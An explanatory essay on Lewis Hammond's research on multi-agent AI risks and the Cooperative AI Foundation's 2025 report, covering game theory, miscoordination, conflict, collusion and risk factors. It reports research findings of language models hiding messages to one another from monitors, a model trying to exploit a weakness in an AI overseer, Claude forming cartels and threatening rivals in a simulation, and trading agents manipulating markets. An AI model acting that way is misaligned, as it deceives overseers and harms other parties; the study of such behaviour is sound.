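# Lewis Hammond on multi-agent risks and cooperative AI

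## Who is Lewis Hammond, and why does he study AI agents in groups?

Lewis Hammond is a computer scientist who studies how AI systems interact. He is research director of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperative AI, which aims to make AI systems help solve cooperation problems among people, AI agents or both. Hammond thinks AI agents that are each safe alone can still do harm when they interact. He therefore considers most AI safety research too narrow, because it focuses on making a single AI system do what a person wants. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report with 44 authors, sets out this argument at length.

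Hammond has a first degree in mathematics and philosophy from Warwick and a master's in artificial intelligence from Edinburgh, according to his University of Oxford profile, *Lewis Hammond*. He then began a doctorate in computer science at Oxford under Michael Wooldridge, Alessandro Abate and Julian Gutierrez, working across game theory, machine learning and verification (proving mathematically that a system has some property). In December 2023 he told an audience that he was finishing it. His Oxford profile mentions only the two earlier degrees, so it is unclear whether he has since received the doctorate.

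He has been the foundation's research director since January 2022, according to The Org's *Lewis Hammond*, and was also its acting executive director for a time. In September 2026 the foundation named Brigit Goebelbecker of the UK AI Security Institute as its first chief executive. The announcement, Fernández Ashman's *CAIF Appoints First CEO* (2026), still identifies Hammond as research director.

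In *Lewis Hammond*, a profile for the Future of Life Institute (a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks), Hammond writes that AI systems broadly more capable than humans may pose an existential risk, and that he wants to see such technology governed safely. This general motive doesn't explain why he chose to study groups of agents, but a small example from game theory explains most of that choice.

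### Two loyal agents and a bad result

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps with some autonomy. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Suppose two fishing companies, A and B, share a lake, and each lets an AI agent decide whether to fish lightly or heavily. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for each company, counting everything the company cares about, with A's number first.

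| | B's agent fishes lightly | B's agent fishes heavily |
|---|---|---|
| **A's agent fishes lightly** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A's agent fishes heavily** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B's agent fishes lightly, A gets 5 from heavy fishing instead of 3 from light fishing. If B's agent fishes heavily, A gets 1 instead of 0. So an agent loyal to A fishes heavily whatever B's agent does, and B's agent reasons the same way. A and B each get 1, although each would have gotten 3 if both agents had fished lightly. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, the most famous example in game theory.

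The result 1, 1 is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. An agent that switched to light fishing would drop from 1 to 0. The result 1, 1 is also the only one in the table off the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where no agent can do better without another doing worse. The lake is a mixed-motive setting, meaning that the agents' goals partly overlap and partly clash. Both companies want fish left in the water, but each would like the other to be the one that fishes less.

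Neither agent has disobeyed or misunderstood anyone, and making either of them more loyal would change nothing. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, a talk on delegation to AI, Hammond separated control problems, where an agent's preferences or abilities fall short of what its principal needs, from cooperation problems, where several agents fail to reach high joint welfare. The lake has only a cooperation problem. One measure he discussed for cooperation problems is the price of anarchy, which is the best possible total divided by the total at the worst equilibrium. For the lake that is 6 divided by 2, so self-interested play destroys two thirds of the available value.

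Changing the game does help. With a 3-point fine on each heavy catch, heavy fishing earns 2 points if the other agent fishes lightly and −2 if it fishes heavily, while light fishing earns 3 and 0, so both agents fish lightly. Repeating the game can also help, if each agent fishes lightly until the other cheats and heavily from then on. Cheating then gains 2 points once but loses 2 in every later round, so it stops being profitable once the chance of another round reaches one half. Heavy fishing by both remains an equilibrium, so repetition makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it. Much of cooperative AI is a search for changes like these that would work between AI agents.

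### The case in three premises

Hammond (2023), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a short talk to safety researchers that shares its title with the later report, gave the argument in outline:

1. Advanced multi-agent systems, in which several agents affect one another's results, will arrive soon, including where the stakes are high.
2. They bring risks that differ in kind from those of a single agent.
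3. Too little work addresses these risks, although there are many ways to make progress.

The forecast has come about half true. In February 2025, Hammond conceded in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* that most of the dynamics he was warning about had not yet emerged, though groups of agents were already trading million-dollar assets and recommending actions to military commanders. In June 2026, he still wrote in the foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* that most existing cases involve teams of agents under one principal. Systems in which agents of many different principals interact were only beginning to appear. This matters because the lake example depends on two principals wanting different things. A company that runs a hundred agents of its own may have trouble coordinating them, but it does not face a Prisoner's Dilemma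 unless those agents have picked up conflicting goals.

The claim that the risks differ in kind is the strongest part of the case, at least in one sense, because nobody who inspected A's agent by itself would find a fault. But two human captains on the lake could also end at 1, 1, and Hammond said in the talk that these risks are not unique to AI systems, though they often take a different form there. It matters how different that form is. Fines, contracts, reputations and embarrassment restrain human captains, and Hammond and colleagues argue that AI could help people get round technical, legal and social barriers of that kind. This is plausible, but it is an empirical claim that a payoff table can't settle.

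Hammond also counts as multi-agent some dangers that have little to do with mixed motives. *Cooperative AI at the Athens Roundtable 2025* (2025), a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation that he wrote with David Norman, then its managing director, describes agents whose actions each look harmless but together create, say, a biosecurity risk. Those agents could all be serving one malicious person. Norman and Hammond concluded that monitoring has to cover the group as well as each model. That point is sound, but someone could accept it without accepting the argument about the lake, and vice versa.

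Hammond gave no figures in the 2023 talk to show how neglected the field is. In *Introduction to Cooperative AI*, a podcast for the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, Hammond said that most AI safety research considers only single-agent settings. Google DeepMind later described its own work similarly, writing in *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) that it had spent the past decade making individual models more capable, helpful and safe. The company was also announcing funding for multi-agent safety research, so the field is less neglected than it was when Hammond first raised the concern.

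The promise of progress had less support, because there were many research directions but few results that anyone could deploy. Hammond opened his 2023 talk by joking that the workshop was meant to be about solutions and he had brought a big list of risks. Fourteen months later, he and his co-authors reported that methods for getting agents to reward one another's cooperation had worked only with fairly simple learning agents. Nobody had yet extended them to agents built on language models.

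### Objections

The obvious objection is that the problems of loyal agents in groups can wait until someone can make a single agent reliably loyal. Hammond grants part of this. The abstract for another version of his introductory talk, *Introduction to Cooperative AI*, calls the case of one system and one human "a natural place to begin", but insufficient in a world of many agents. That doesn't explain why researchers should study groups before solving the single-agent case. The 2025 report has a better reply, which is that many schemes for making a single system safe already use several, for instance one model that oversees another, and they fail if the models collude. On that view, the work can't be done strictly in sequence. Hammond doesn't estimate in his talks how much effort should move from single agents to groups.

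Hammond and his co-authors expect more capable agents to cooperate better when they share exactly the same goal, since better communication and reasoning should remove much of the difficulty. When goals conflict, they warn that greater capability may make outcomes worse. In the lake example, a more capable agent would work out faster that heavy fishing benefits it, but it might also find a way to make its promises binding. They also acknowledge that AI could monitor agreements or mediate disputes. Nobody can tell from theory alone whether the helpful or harmful effects of capability are stronger.

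In *2 Mixed Motive Settings*, part of an online course, the Cooperative AI Foundation accepts that AI agents won't necessarily behave like selfish humans, but says developers have financial reasons to make them strategic and hard to exploit. The table supports this, since an agent that always fishes lightly earns its owner 0 against a less scrupulous rival, and the owner will soon want a different agent. But this argument is a forecast about markets, and the foundation says in the same lesson that current language models are so accommodating that it sees no salient harm from dilemmas of this type. By August 2026 the foundation had published a post on lessons from multi-agent safety incidents, though such incidents aren't necessarily social dilemmas.

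Hammond's side has its weakest answer to the worry that the skills that help agents cooperate also help them collude and threaten. Suppose A's agent can make binding promises. It can promise to fish lightly if and only if B's agent does, and both companies get 3 points. But it can also promise to fish lightly only if B's agent fishes lightly and hands over 1.5 points. B's loyal agent accepts because B ends up with 1.5 points, compared with 1 if it refuses, and A gets 4.5. Each agent therefore has a dangerous incentive to commit before the other does.

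The Cooperative AI Foundation addresses this openly. Its *7 Back-fire Risks* explains that understanding other minds also helps with manipulation, and that the power to punish, which sustains social norms, also serves coercion. It adds that there is no clear technical line between cooperation and collusion. Its remedy is differential progress, which means advancing the abilities that mostly help faster than those that can equally do harm. The foundation admits that it isn't yet clear what this would look like in cooperative AI. In practice, researchers weigh the risk project by project and ask safety-minded colleagues for advice. The foundation also writes that strong powers of influence would make a misaligned system much more dangerous, and that this is a good reason for care until people are confident about solving alignment. That comes close to conceding the objection about order, at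 least for this part of the research.

Tilli (2024), a member of the foundation's staff, offers a further defence in *Cooperative AI: Three things that confused me as a beginner*, arguing that others are developing these abilities anyway, so the field should study and steer them. When a reader worried that more cooperative AIs might collude to break a safety scheme, Tilli replied that detecting and preventing collusion was already a priority for grants. This justifies studying the abilities, but it is a weaker justification for paying people to improve them.

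### What the foundation does with the case

The Cooperative AI Foundation started with $15 million from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, now called Macroscopic Ventures, according to the EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation*. It chooses what to support by importance, neglectedness and tractability, with the AI systems of the next 10 to 20 years in mind. Hammond co-leads research, grantmaking and strategy.

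As of December 2024, the Cooperative AI Foundation listed twelve research grants totaling about $2.72 million plus £176,370 and €172,000. The two largest, of $500,000 each, went to Vincent Conitzer's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon, for work on the decision theory and game theory of cooperating machines, and to a Stanford project on how people judge whether an agent helped or hindered another. A grant of $293,574 to Max Kleiman-Weiner at the University of Washington funds research on how norms of cooperation emerge among self-interested agents, including in shared-resource problems much like the lake. Seven of the grantees on that list became co-authors of the 2025 report. This overlap suggests how small the field was, and it makes agreement among leading researchers weaker evidence than it looks.

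The foundation also trains people. It has run summer schools since 2023, announced groups of PhD fellows in January 2025 and February 2026, and in June 2026 finished what it calls Africa's first cooperative AI fellowship.

The largest sum came that same month, when the foundation opened a funding call worth up to $10 million with Schmidt Sciences (a philanthropic funder), Google DeepMind and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, with support from Google.org. Projects last one or two years and can receive up to $300,000, or up to $1 million for more ambitious ones. The partners asked for realistic test environments, studies of how networks of agents fail, stress tests of the systems agents use to establish identity and reputation, and ways to monitor whole populations of agents. Schmidt Sciences runs the process. The full call, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety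 for a Multi-Agent World*, lists the 2025 report as one of three papers that inspired it. The partners expect market forces to solve some of the problems, and one criterion for choosing projects is whether companies are unlikely to solve the problem on their own.

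## In what ways can AI agents fail together?

The report, published in February 2025, divides the failures of groups of AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Work on it began in 2023, when staff of the Cooperative AI Foundation discussed the subject with members of what is now the UK AI Security Institute. That year the foundation and Apart Research, an AI safety organization, also ran a hackathon that produced some of the case studies, and Hammond previewed the argument in talks.

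Its authors appear in five groups, in rough order of contribution: Hammond as lead author, 6 organizers, 12 major contributors, 12 minor contributors and 13 advisers. According to a note on the first page, authorship doesn't mean endorsing every claim, and the views aren't necessarily the foundation's. Hammond led and edited the whole paper, but of the three sections on failures, he led only the one on collusion. Jakob Foerster led the section on miscoordination, and Jesse Clifton, Edward Hughes and Joel Leibo led the one on conflict.

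Hammond and colleagues leave out any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system. That excludes alignment, the problem of getting one system to have the goals its makers intend. They also acknowledge neglecting almost all the benefits of multi-agent systems, such as help with cooperation and a wider spread of AI's gains. That is reasonable in a catalog of risks, but it means nobody can use the report to judge whether a world full of AI agents would be better or worse overall.

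### Two questions behind the three failures

The classification rests on two questions. Do we want these agents to cooperate? And are their goals identical, partly overlapping or completely opposed?

When we want AI agents to cooperate and they don't, the failure is miscoordination if their goals are identical and conflict if their goals only partly overlap. Conflict covers any outcome off the Pareto frontier, so an overfished lake counts as well as a war. Collusion is cooperation we don't want, for instance between rival sellers.

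When two agents have completely opposed goals, it makes no sense to say that they failed to cooperate, because cooperating could not have benefited both. If they are dividing $10, for example, whatever one gains the other loses. For the same reason they have nothing to collude about, although if a third agent joined, two could collude against it.

Agents have identical goals only if they win or lose as a team. Two agents that want the same prize have clashing goals if only one can win it. Identical goals are rare among people, since even teammates may care who scores, but they are easy to arrange with AI because one owner can give a hundred agents exactly the same objective.

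The distinction also explains why Hammond and his co-authors expect greater capability to reduce miscoordination but perhaps worsen conflict and collusion. When agents share a goal, one can announce what it will do and the others can follow, because the leader has no reason to lie and the followers have no reason to deviate. Miscoordination then happens mostly when agents have no time to talk or don't realize they need to. But in conflict and collusion, the agents' own goals work against the result we want.

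### Miscoordination: two drivers and an ambulance

Sumeet Motwani, one of the co-authors, contributed an experiment on miscoordination. Motwani further trained two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model. One learned the US rule that drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned an Indian rule that they move left. The two had to make way for an ambulance behind them on a simulated two-lane road. Another model described the scene in words, and each driver picked a move, such as changing lanes or holding its speed. The two drivers blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 simulations. Copies of GPT-3.5 without the extra training blocked it in 2 of 40.

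Motwani taught the models opposite rules and then tested them in the situation where those rules conflict, so the 77.5% failure rate can't be used to estimate how often real cars would block an ambulance. A real carmaker would install the rules of the country the car drives in. The experiment also lacked a pair of drivers trained on the same country's rules, which would have shown whether the extra training itself impaired the models. Hammond and colleagues call it a simple experiment that may not reflect cars with complex sensors and continuous steering.

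It does show that two agents can each follow a sensible rule, share a goal and still fail, and that these two seldom found a way around the problem. A more realistic worry is that agents will follow different conventions that nobody thought to compare. If one company's scheduling agent treats silence as consent and another's treats it as refusal, each will pass its own company's tests, but the two could still misunderstand each other.

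### Conflict: shared resources and simulated wars

The report's main experiment on conflict is GovSim, a simulation much like the lake in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti, Jin and colleagues used it to test 15 language models. Five copies of a model share a fishing lake, a pasture or a river that factories pollute, and they can talk between rounds. *Theory of Scene* (2026), which uses a version without talking, gives the rules of the fishing game. The lake holds at most 100 units of fish. Whatever the agents leave doubles before the next round, up to that limit, and the lake collapses if the stock falls below 5. A game lasts at most 12 rounds.

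Five agents can therefore take 10 units each forever, because the 50 they leave grow back to 100. If they each take just 2 more, the first catch leaves 40, which grow to 80. The second leaves 20, which grow to 40, and the third empties the lake for all of them.

Even the best model kept its resource from collapsing in less than 54% of cases. Agents that couldn't communicate overused the resource by 22%. Groups lasted four simulated months longer when a prompt made each agent consider what would happen if everyone acted as it did.

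Those results are weaker evidence for Hammond's argument than they look. Piatti and colleagues suspect that the agents failed because they couldn't foresee the long-term effects of greed, and *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) gives the same explanation for most of the failures. But an agent that empties the lake because it can't follow the doubling is making a mistake that also hurts its own principal, rather than facing a Prisoner's Dilemma, and a better model should stop making that mistake. In line with this, *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* cites work from 2025 in which agents that explicitly considered future consequences managed shared resources better.

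Newer studies suggest that better reasoning isn't enough to make agents cooperate. According to *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), it hasn't reliably done so in experiments, and capable models can fail even when they would lose nothing by coordinating. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents in a version of GovSim could write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. They wrote laws that would have saved the group, including some that expelled members, but then voted them down. Letting the models reason for longer helped only partly.

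Voting down a law is closer to what Hammond means by conflict, since the agents rejected a solution they had found. But the result is hard to judge, because in the harshest setting the lake couldn't feed all five agents from fishing alone, and we may want AI agents to refuse to expel a colleague.

The military evidence in the report also comes from older models. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, put language models in charge of eight imaginary nations. All five models tested escalated at times, even when the scenario began without conflict, and some of their actions were nuclear. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 escalated least, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 escalated most. Three of the paper's six authors later co-wrote the 2025 report.

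All five models faced the same strategic situation, so if some escalated much less than others, part of the problem lies in the individual model. Ordinary single-agent training might reduce that part. Hammond and colleagues note that a sufficiently robust AI could be better than people at avoiding needless escalation, but they also cite studies in which language models were often more aggressive than people.

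Researchers have since moved to harder tests. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) places frontier models in seven nuclear crises, with 30 possible moves that range from proposing a ceasefire to destroying the enemy's capital. The subtitle describes the models as showing "sophisticated reasoning", but such reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to restraint. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) adds decisions about proliferation and arms control.

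### The Concordia contest

Hammond was more directly involved in the Concordia contest, a competition to build cooperative agents held at the 2024 NeurIPS machine learning conference. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest* lists him as one of 14 organizers, most of them from Google DeepMind, the foundation and universities. He also co-wrote the results paper, *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025). The paper doesn't list individual contributions, so its findings are attributable only to the group.

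Concordia works like a tabletop role-playing game. Each agent writes what it wants to do, and a game master, run by a language model, decides what happens. The contest used five settings:

- Merchants haggle over the price of fruit.
- Friends with different tastes try to end up in the same pub, which may turn out to be closed.
- Workers decide whether to strike. Everyone gains if enough of them do, but each striker gives up wages.
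- The elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders while keeping their own villagers happy.
- Contestants on a reality show talk and then play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Entrants all used the same small model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so that nobody could win by paying for a better one. They wrote code around it that could store memories, calculate payoffs or make the model guess what the other agents wanted. Altogether, 197 people took part, and 25 teams submitted a final agent.

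The organizers then put each agent into 14 scenarios that its makers hadn't seen. In some, copies of the agent formed the majority, which tested whether a cooperative group could withstand a selfish minority. In others, the agent was a newcomer among the organizers' own characters and had to fit in with their customs. A language model scored the outcomes, and the organizers ranked the agents by Elo rating, as in chess.

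The average score was 0.426, on a scale from the worst possible score in a scenario (0) to the best (1). This isn't the share of the time that agents cooperated. In the Prisoner's Dilemma at the lake, two agents that both fished lightly would score only 0.6 each on this scale, because the best possible score there comes from cheating a cooperative partner. But the organizers designed their scenarios so that cheating usually lowered an agent's own score, which makes 0.426 look worse than it would at the lake.

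Comparing the entries with the organizers' ready-made "rational agent" is more informative. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest* reports that 15 entries beat the best ready-made agent. Smith and colleagues found that only five did significantly better than the rational agent, while most did about the same or significantly worse. Both findings can be true because many of the leads were too small to distinguish from luck. Scores fell by 10 to 20 percentage points when a scenario called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behavior.

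Taehun Cha, a PhD candidate at Korea University, won with an agent that looked for common ground while considering its own expected profit. It had come only fourth in the first round. In the final, the top five entries and the baseline rational agent played one another, and the first-round leader came last by Elo rating, behind the baseline. How well an agent cooperates evidently depends a lot on which other agents it plays with, which supports Hammond's view that testing agents in isolation is not enough.

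Some entries behaved in more worrying ways. One tried to recognize and cooperate with copies of itself. Another tried to manipulate its opponents by repeating altered versions of what they had said. Persuasion was also the main ability that separated the best agents from the rational agent, and it is useful for both honest negotiation and manipulation.

The contest is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. Gemma 2 sometimes produced no meaningful output, so a low score could reflect confusion rather than selfishness. Several entrants reported much higher scores in the practice scenarios, which suggests they had tuned their agents too closely to those scenarios. Of the 20 teams that answered a survey, 14 felt they had too little computing power.

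### Collusion: the price of gasoline

Hammond and colleagues define collusion more broadly than the law usually does. It needn't involve intent, and even agents with identical goals can collude if we didn't want them to work together. Their best real-world example is a study of German gas stations, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020). Pricing software that learns from past results became widely available in Germany in 2017. German stations have had to report price changes in real time since 2013, so the software could closely track competitors' prices.

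The economists couldn't see which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it when a station's behavior changed suddenly in at least two ways within four weeks, such as more price changes per day and faster reactions to rivals. Stations that buy software may differ from others in ways that also affect profit, so the economists used a station's brand to predict adoption. If most of a brand's stations had adopted, headquarters had probably encouraged it, whatever the local conditions.

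According to the 2025 report, adoption raised margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices, by 28% in markets with two stations and by 9% at stations with competitors. The report omits that Assad and colleagues, in the working paper, found the 28% rise only where both stations adopted, and no change where just one did. Their estimates grew in later versions of the paper.

| Version | Average rise in margins | Rise where all local stations adopted |
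|---|---|---|
| Working paper, 2020 | 9% (stations with competitors) | 28% (two stations) |
| Draft by Assad and colleagues, 2021 | 9% (all adopters) | 38% (two stations) |
| Summary by two of the authors, 2023 | about 15% (all adopters) | almost 40% (two or three stations) |

The last row comes from Clark and Ershov (2023), *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, which describes the then-forthcoming version of the paper. The abstract of the published version, by Assad and colleagues (2024), gives no percentages but reports the same pattern. Margins rose only at stations with competitors, and in markets of two or three stations, only if all of them adopted algorithmic pricing.

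So the report understates the later estimates and omits that the software didn't help stations with no rivals. That omitted detail makes collusion plausible, because software that was simply better at predicting demand should have helped those stations too. In the 2021 draft, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which is consistent with the programs needing time to learn. Stations also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase.

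The same threat of retaliation that can save the lake when the game repeats also makes it unprofitable for a station to cut its price, so drivers pay more. Fast software strengthens the effect, because a station that cuts its price has almost no time to win customers before its rival does the same.

The evidence is still indirect. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behavior by any of the companies, and nobody could observe whether neighboring stations used the same supplier's program, which might have been enough to coordinate their prices. These programs are much simpler than today's AI agents. A study of more advanced systems, which Hammond co-wrote, found that language models can hide messages to one another in innocent-looking text, and that more capable models do so more successfully.

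### How much can games tell us?

Apart from the gas stations, nearly all of this evidence comes from games and simulations, and Hammond's own Cooperative AI Foundation has published a strong criticism of such work. In *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* (November 2025), Cecilia Elena Tilli argues that toy experiments with current language models can't provide robust evidence about how advanced agents will behave in the real world. Hammond gave comments on the paper, and a later version, *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, followed in 2026.

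Tilli argues that simple games are too unlike real situations, while complicated games make it hard to tell an uncooperative agent from a confused one. Language models also react strongly to how a game is worded, and their training data probably covers the famous games. They may detect that they are being tested and behave differently. Current agents also don't pursue goals very consistently, so an agent that cooperates may just be failing to pursue its own interest, which Tilli worries could give false reassurance. The same problem applies to alarming results, since an agent that empties a lake may not have been pursuing its own interest either.

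Tilli's remedy is to study particular properties of agents instead of whole scenarios. Researchers would measure how strongly an agent shows a property, such as patience, spite or a tendency to keep promises even to its own disadvantage, and separately establish how that property affects group outcomes. The GovSim prompt about everyone acting alike is an example of the second step. Because researchers can test one property with many tasks, the wording of any single task matters less, and some tasks may be harder for agents to recognize as tests.

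The 2026 version includes "interactive properties", which appear only in relation to other agents. Researchers therefore can't predict how a group will behave just by measuring each agent's patience and honesty alone, which supports Hammond's case for testing agents together. Even the properties that researchers can measure in isolation may be good or bad depending on the situation. Patience helps agents preserve a lake, but it also helps gas stations keep prices high.

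The approach could fail if researchers overlook an important property or define one badly. Tilli would therefore keep simulations to check predictions about agents whose properties are already known. Games may also be useful for comparing rules instead of agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes CoopEval, a 2026 benchmark that keeps the models and games the same and varies the mechanism meant to sustain cooperation. Real incidents, like those Anderson examines in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, at least avoid the artificiality of a test.

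## What makes these failures more likely, and what does the report recommend?

Hammond and colleagues use the term "risk factor" for conditions that lead to failures such as miscoordination, conflict and collusion, largely regardless of what the agents want. Suppose one fishing agent knows how many fish are left in the lake and another doesn't. This difference in knowledge may lead them to miscoordinate if they share an owner, or to come into conflict if their owners are rivals. Risk factors can also combine. Missing information may start a conflict, fast reactions may escalate it, and a lack of trust may keep anyone from ending it.

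The report lists seven factors that make these failures more likely. Hammond contributed to all seven sections but led none of them, so much of the analysis is probably his co-authors' work.

### The seven risk factors

Information asymmetry means that one agent knows something relevant that another doesn't. Suppose an agent is selling a spare part that is worthless to its owner. Half the buyers would pay up to $10 for it and the other half up to $4, and the agent can't tell them apart. Asking $10 earns $5 on average and asking $4 earns $4, so the agent asks $10. Half the time there is no sale, although both sides would have gained from a deal at $3. A smarter agent would ask the same price, which is why Hammond and colleagues doubt that general progress in AI will solve such problems. One remedy they discuss would let a buyer's agent prove that it can pay only $4, with a guarantee that the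 proof won't leave it worse off.

Agents can also mislead one another deliberately. In an experiment by Shearer and colleagues, a trading agent rewarded for profit rather than deception learned by trial and error to raise its profit by manipulating a financial benchmark, which gave other traders a false picture of the market. In a related study, Wang and Wellman found that a manipulator could adapt to evade detectors as they improved, but its manipulation then worked less well, which suggests that detection can help even when it doesn't catch the manipulator.

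Network effects arise from the way agents are connected. Quentin Feuillade-Montixi, a co-author, tested how well facts survive a chain of AI rewrites. GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each of 100 BuzzFeed news articles. GPT-3.5 then rewrote each article repeatedly in different styles, such as for teenagers or with a humorous tone. After every rewrite, a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 answered the original questions from the new text, and GPT-4 graded the answers. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite.

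That works out to an average loss of about 6% per rewrite, which an editor checking a single step might tolerate. But a wrong answer could mean that the rewrite had dropped a detail rather than introduced a falsehood, and a humorous version for teenagers is bound to drop some details. The experiment also didn't include human rewriters for comparison, and they distort stories too. Hammond and colleagues worry more generally that most agents will run on a few companies' models, so that one flaw could make many of them fail at once.

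Selection pressures determine which kinds of agents survive training and the market. If developers keep the agents that beat their rivals, rather than those that earn the most, 1 point each at the lake looks as good as 3 points each. Vallinder and Hughes had groups of language models play a repeated cooperation game over several generations, with later agents inheriting successful strategies. Claude models kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. GPT-4 started at around 70% and declined, and Gemini was often below 60%. The report's title for this case study, "Cooperation Fails to Culturally Evolve among LLM Agents", is too gloomy, since cooperation held up in one of the three groups.

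Newer evidence suggests that training can make these failures more likely. Anderson describes a simulated business competition in which Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals. Anthropic traced this behavior to business-specific training and to training meant to make Claude resistant to hostile agents. The behavior disappeared when the company left that training out of a later model.

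Destabilizing dynamics occur when agents keep adapting to one another. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon raised the price of a biology textbook to $24 million because each kept reacting to the other's price. Ordinary pricing rules can cause this. If one program always charges 1% less than its rival and the other always charges 25% more, prices rise by about 24% per round, and a $50 book costs over $1 million after 47 rounds.

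The report's main example is the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Trading volume was almost eight times what it had been at the same time the day before. Later studies concluded that high-speed trading algorithms contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary imbalances, but didn't cause it. The crash is better evidence about speed than about advanced AI, because those algorithms were far simpler than today's agents.

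The fifth factor is commitment and trust. An agent that can't make believable promises may miss a good deal, but the ability to make them also lets an agent make believable threats, as A's agent did when it demanded 1.5 points at the lake. An extreme case is Perimeter, nicknamed Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union developed to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if an attack had incapacitated its leaders. Hammond and colleagues describe it as automatic and largely irrevocable, which made the threat credible but would have left little chance to correct a mistake.

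The report recommends keeping humans in the loop, but a threat is weaker if a human can cancel it, so governments and companies have a reason to remove that person. Human oversight can also fail. In 2003, an automated US missile defense system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board, although the system's operators had a minute to override it.

Emergent agency is the most speculative factor. Groups of AI agents might acquire abilities or goals that no member has, much as a termite colony can build a mound that no single termite could. This is the only factor without a case study, because Hammond and colleagues knew of no example among advanced AI agents. They suggest using causal games, a kind of model that Hammond helped develop, to look for group goals.

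Multi-agent security covers attacks on agents and attacks that become possible when there are many agents. Jones and colleagues found that combining two models produced vulnerable code 43% of the time, compared with less than 3% for single models. Testing each model separately would have missed most of that danger.

Alexander Meinke, another co-author, tested whether a model would attack an AI overseer. He trained a small model on documents about a weakness in such overseers. The model tried to exploit the weakness in about 4% of cases when the instructions said another model would score its work, and never when they said a human would. The attempts quickly became more frequent when the model was rewarded for high scores. Because Meinke supplied the documents, the experiment shows that a model can use such knowledge, but not how often a model would come across it.

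### How useful is the list?

Hammond and colleagues stress that the seven factors are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. The Flash Crash, for instance, would fit about as well under network effects. The factors also differ in kind. Information asymmetry is a condition, emergent agency is a possible result of other conditions, and multi-agent security is, taken literally, a field of research. The list is useful as a set of reminders, but the number of factors that apply to a system is not a measure of its danger.

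A bigger limitation is that the report neither ranks the factors nor estimates how likely they are to cause harm, though it calls for new methods to find out. A funder with money for one project therefore can't use the list to choose between work on market crashes and work on emergent goals.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) provide some of the missing numbers in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, though for multi-agent risks as a whole. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over three rounds, letting them see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. The experts did not place multi-agent risks among the five most severe, but they gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if companies and governments took cost-effective precautions.

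A catastrophe could mean over a million deaths, but it could also mean a loss of over $100 billion, a tenth of what the Flash Crash briefly wiped out. The experts also rated severity only for risks in their own areas, so the rating for multi-agent risks probably came from people already worried about them. At least four people who wrote the 2025 report took part in the study. One expert called multi-agent risks more of a catalyst for other risks. If that is right, a separate ranking understates their importance, because some of the harm they cause will be counted under cyberattacks or false information.

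Published criticism of the list has been mild. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) call the report's categorization "simple". They generalize many of its risks, add new ones and focus on harm to society as a whole, using scenarios about an electricity grid and a welfare system. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) combines the report's three failure modes with another classification and arranges the result by level, from failures of one agent to failures that can't be traced to any one part. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) refers to "seven distinct risk factors", although Hammond and his co-authors had warned that the factors overlap.

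### What the report recommends

The recommendations cover evaluation, mitigation and collaboration. For evaluation, Hammond and colleagues want developers to test agents together, with varied and sometimes malicious partners. They also propose traps in which an agent is led to think nobody is watching and has a chance to cheat the others. This would catch agents that cooperate only under supervision, provided they don't recognize the trap.

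Hammond and his coauthors suggest that regulators could require automatic pauses when a group of agents' behavior crosses some threshold, much as stock exchanges halt trading. A price limit would have stopped the textbook-pricing programs long before they reached $24 million. But it is hard to choose a threshold for situations that nobody has seen before.

Collaboration means borrowing from fields that already manage interacting systems, such as finance. This takes expertise, as the report's own example shows. Exchanges set a minimum step by which prices can move. Hammond and colleagues write in the section on collusion that a larger step can obstruct collusion between algorithms, but in the section on governance they write that a smaller step may reduce the incentive to collude. They cite the same paper for both claims. A regulator who relied on the wrong one could make collusion easier.

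Alan Chan led the governance section, which argues that companies won't do enough by themselves because many of these risks are collective action problems. For example, developers may have to test their agents against one another's, but commercial secrecy discourages this. Governments could help arrange joint tests through their AI safety institutes.

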